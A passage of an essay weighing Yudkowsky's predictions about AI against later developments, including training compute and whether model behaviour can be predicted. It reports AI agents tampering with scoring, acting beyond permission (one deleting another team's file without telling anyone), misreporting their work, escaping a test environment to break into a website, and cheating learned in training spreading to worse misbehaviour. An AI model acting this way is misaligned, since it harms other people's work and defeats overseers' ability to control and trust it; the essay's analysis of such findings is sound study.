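Yudkowsky was more careful, since he granted that enough computing power would eventually work. But one plan he rejected, running the best neural network on a very fast computer, is closer to what happened than anything he recommended.

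Yudkowsky could defend himself by saying that training did the searching. Nobody had to work out how to recognise a cat or prove a theorem because a computer tried billions of small adjustments, at enormous cost. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. DeepMind's 2022 model trained on about 10,000 times as much. Under the formula for L, halving the part of the error that depends on data takes about twelve times as much text. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that building a mind without understanding it is very hard, and companies overcame the difficulty by spending money.

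Training AI systems turned out to take far less computation than rerunning evolution would. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate for a full rerun of evolution is 10^34 operations a second for a year, or about 3 × 10^41 in total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which is about 600 trillion times fewer. Part of the difference comes from using gradient descent instead of blind mutation. Another part comes from training on text in which people had already written down much of what they had worked out, so Hanson was right about the value of inherited knowledge.

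The defence also changes the claim, because Yudkowsky wanted *people* to understand intelligence before they built it. A search that finds a working set of weights gives them a machine they still have to explain. He was right that the problem was hard, but wrong to treat understanding as the only practical way to solve it. Nobody knows whether understanding first would have been cheaper or faster, because nobody has managed it.

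### The claim that nobody could predict the result

Yudkowsky's warning about prediction has held up best. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT the next month, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the news to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI then confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it was worse than its predecessor at staying within the tasks it had permission to do and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

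OpenAI probably would not have trained and scheduled a model that it then had to withhold if it could have predicted the model's behaviour from its design. Still, it found the problem through testing before the public used the model, without needing to know what mechanism caused it. Hillis thought people come to trust pilots in roughly this way. Such testing is reassuring as long as dangerous behaviour shows up in the tests.

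Outside testers find large differences in how much models cheat. The security company Gray Swan runs a test, part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which AI agents do 25 kinds of ordinary task that give them a chance to cheat. The company counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or does something it has no permission to do. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

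| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These developers train large networks in broadly similar ways, yet the rates differ by a factor of almost 80. Even the rates for two Google models from the same month differ by more than a factor of two. Nobody could have predicted these numbers from the general training method alone.

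The low rates at the top of the table count against the most pessimistic version of Yudkowsky's warning, that such builders couldn't predict any good outcome. Anyone who has seen these results can predict that GPT-6.2 Astra will usually do such tasks honestly. But an agent that rarely cheats can still be likely to cheat at least once over many tasks. If it cheats in 0.8 per cent of its tasks, independently each time, the chance that it gets through 100 tasks without cheating is 0.992^100, or 45 per cent.

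The prediction also holds only for situations like those in the test, and agents have surprised their makers in other situations. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. InternetUA adds that Anthropic published research in August on models that had learned to cheat during training. Those models went on to misbehave in more serious ways that they hadn't been trained to, so a developer who accidentally rewards the wrong thing may not be able to tell how much other misbehavior will result.
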